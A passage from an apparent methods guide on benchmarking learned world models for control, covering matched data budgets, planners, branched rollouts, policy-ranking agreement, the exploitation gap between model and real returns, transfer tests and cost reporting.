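2. **Share the data and the budget.** Every model gets the same recordings, the same number of tuning runs and the same limit on GPU hours. Pretraining counts as extra data, so a model built on DINOv2 should also have a version trained from scratch. A direct policy trained on the same recordings shows whether the world model was worth having.

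3. **Use a fixed planner and each model's native one.** The fixed planner gives every model the same number of rollouts and the same way of sampling actions, so differences in success come mainly from the models and their costs. The native planner shows what each system can do as its designers intended. If the order changes, as it did with policy training in the Pong study, both results belong in the report.

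4. **Branch from the same start.** Return the environment to a saved state, execute several different action sequences, and compare the real results with the predicted ones. The measurement should use quantities that matter to the task, such as rewards or object positions. Errors that all the branches share should appear separately from errors in the differences between them. For a MuZero-style model, the comparison has to use rewards and values.

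5. **Measure policy-ranking agreement** if the model will judge policies. The policies should include weak ones, close competitors and some that behave unlike the training data. Alongside the correlation, report the error in each success rate and

$$\text{ranking agreement}=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

for $n$ policies, with an interval.

6. **Measure the exploitation gap.** Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy or plan that an optimiser found using the model. The gap is

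$$\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi),$$

its return in the model minus its return in the real environment. For the controller trained in Ha and Schmidhuber's least random Doom model, it was 1,893 frames. Reporting the gap after several amounts of search shows whether more optimisation makes it worse.

7. **Test transfer.** Repeat the test with new policies, goals and rewards under the same physics, without retraining the encoder. AnyGoal is a good pattern for the goals. New rewards should include one that depends on something unpredictable and one that depends on something the agent can't control.

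8. **Report cost and variation.** Costs include GPU hours, time per decision, real experience and human labels. Results should cover at least five training runs per model, with the number of test episodes, a result for every task and intervals that reflect both sources of noise. *From Observations to Events* (2026) includes another useful figure, the probability that one agent beats another on a randomly chosen task, which a single huge score can't inflate. Tuning should finish before anyone looks at the test episodes.

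The full protocol is practical in simulation, where resetting is easy. For a physical robot, Yu and colleagues suggest a minimum of a few matched action branches, three to five policies of clearly different strength, and a check on whether the plans that the model rates highest work. This smaller test would catch a simulator that ignores actions or shows failed grasps as successes. It couldn't reliably distinguish between two good policies, and a planner might still find errors in the simulator that the few real trials missed.
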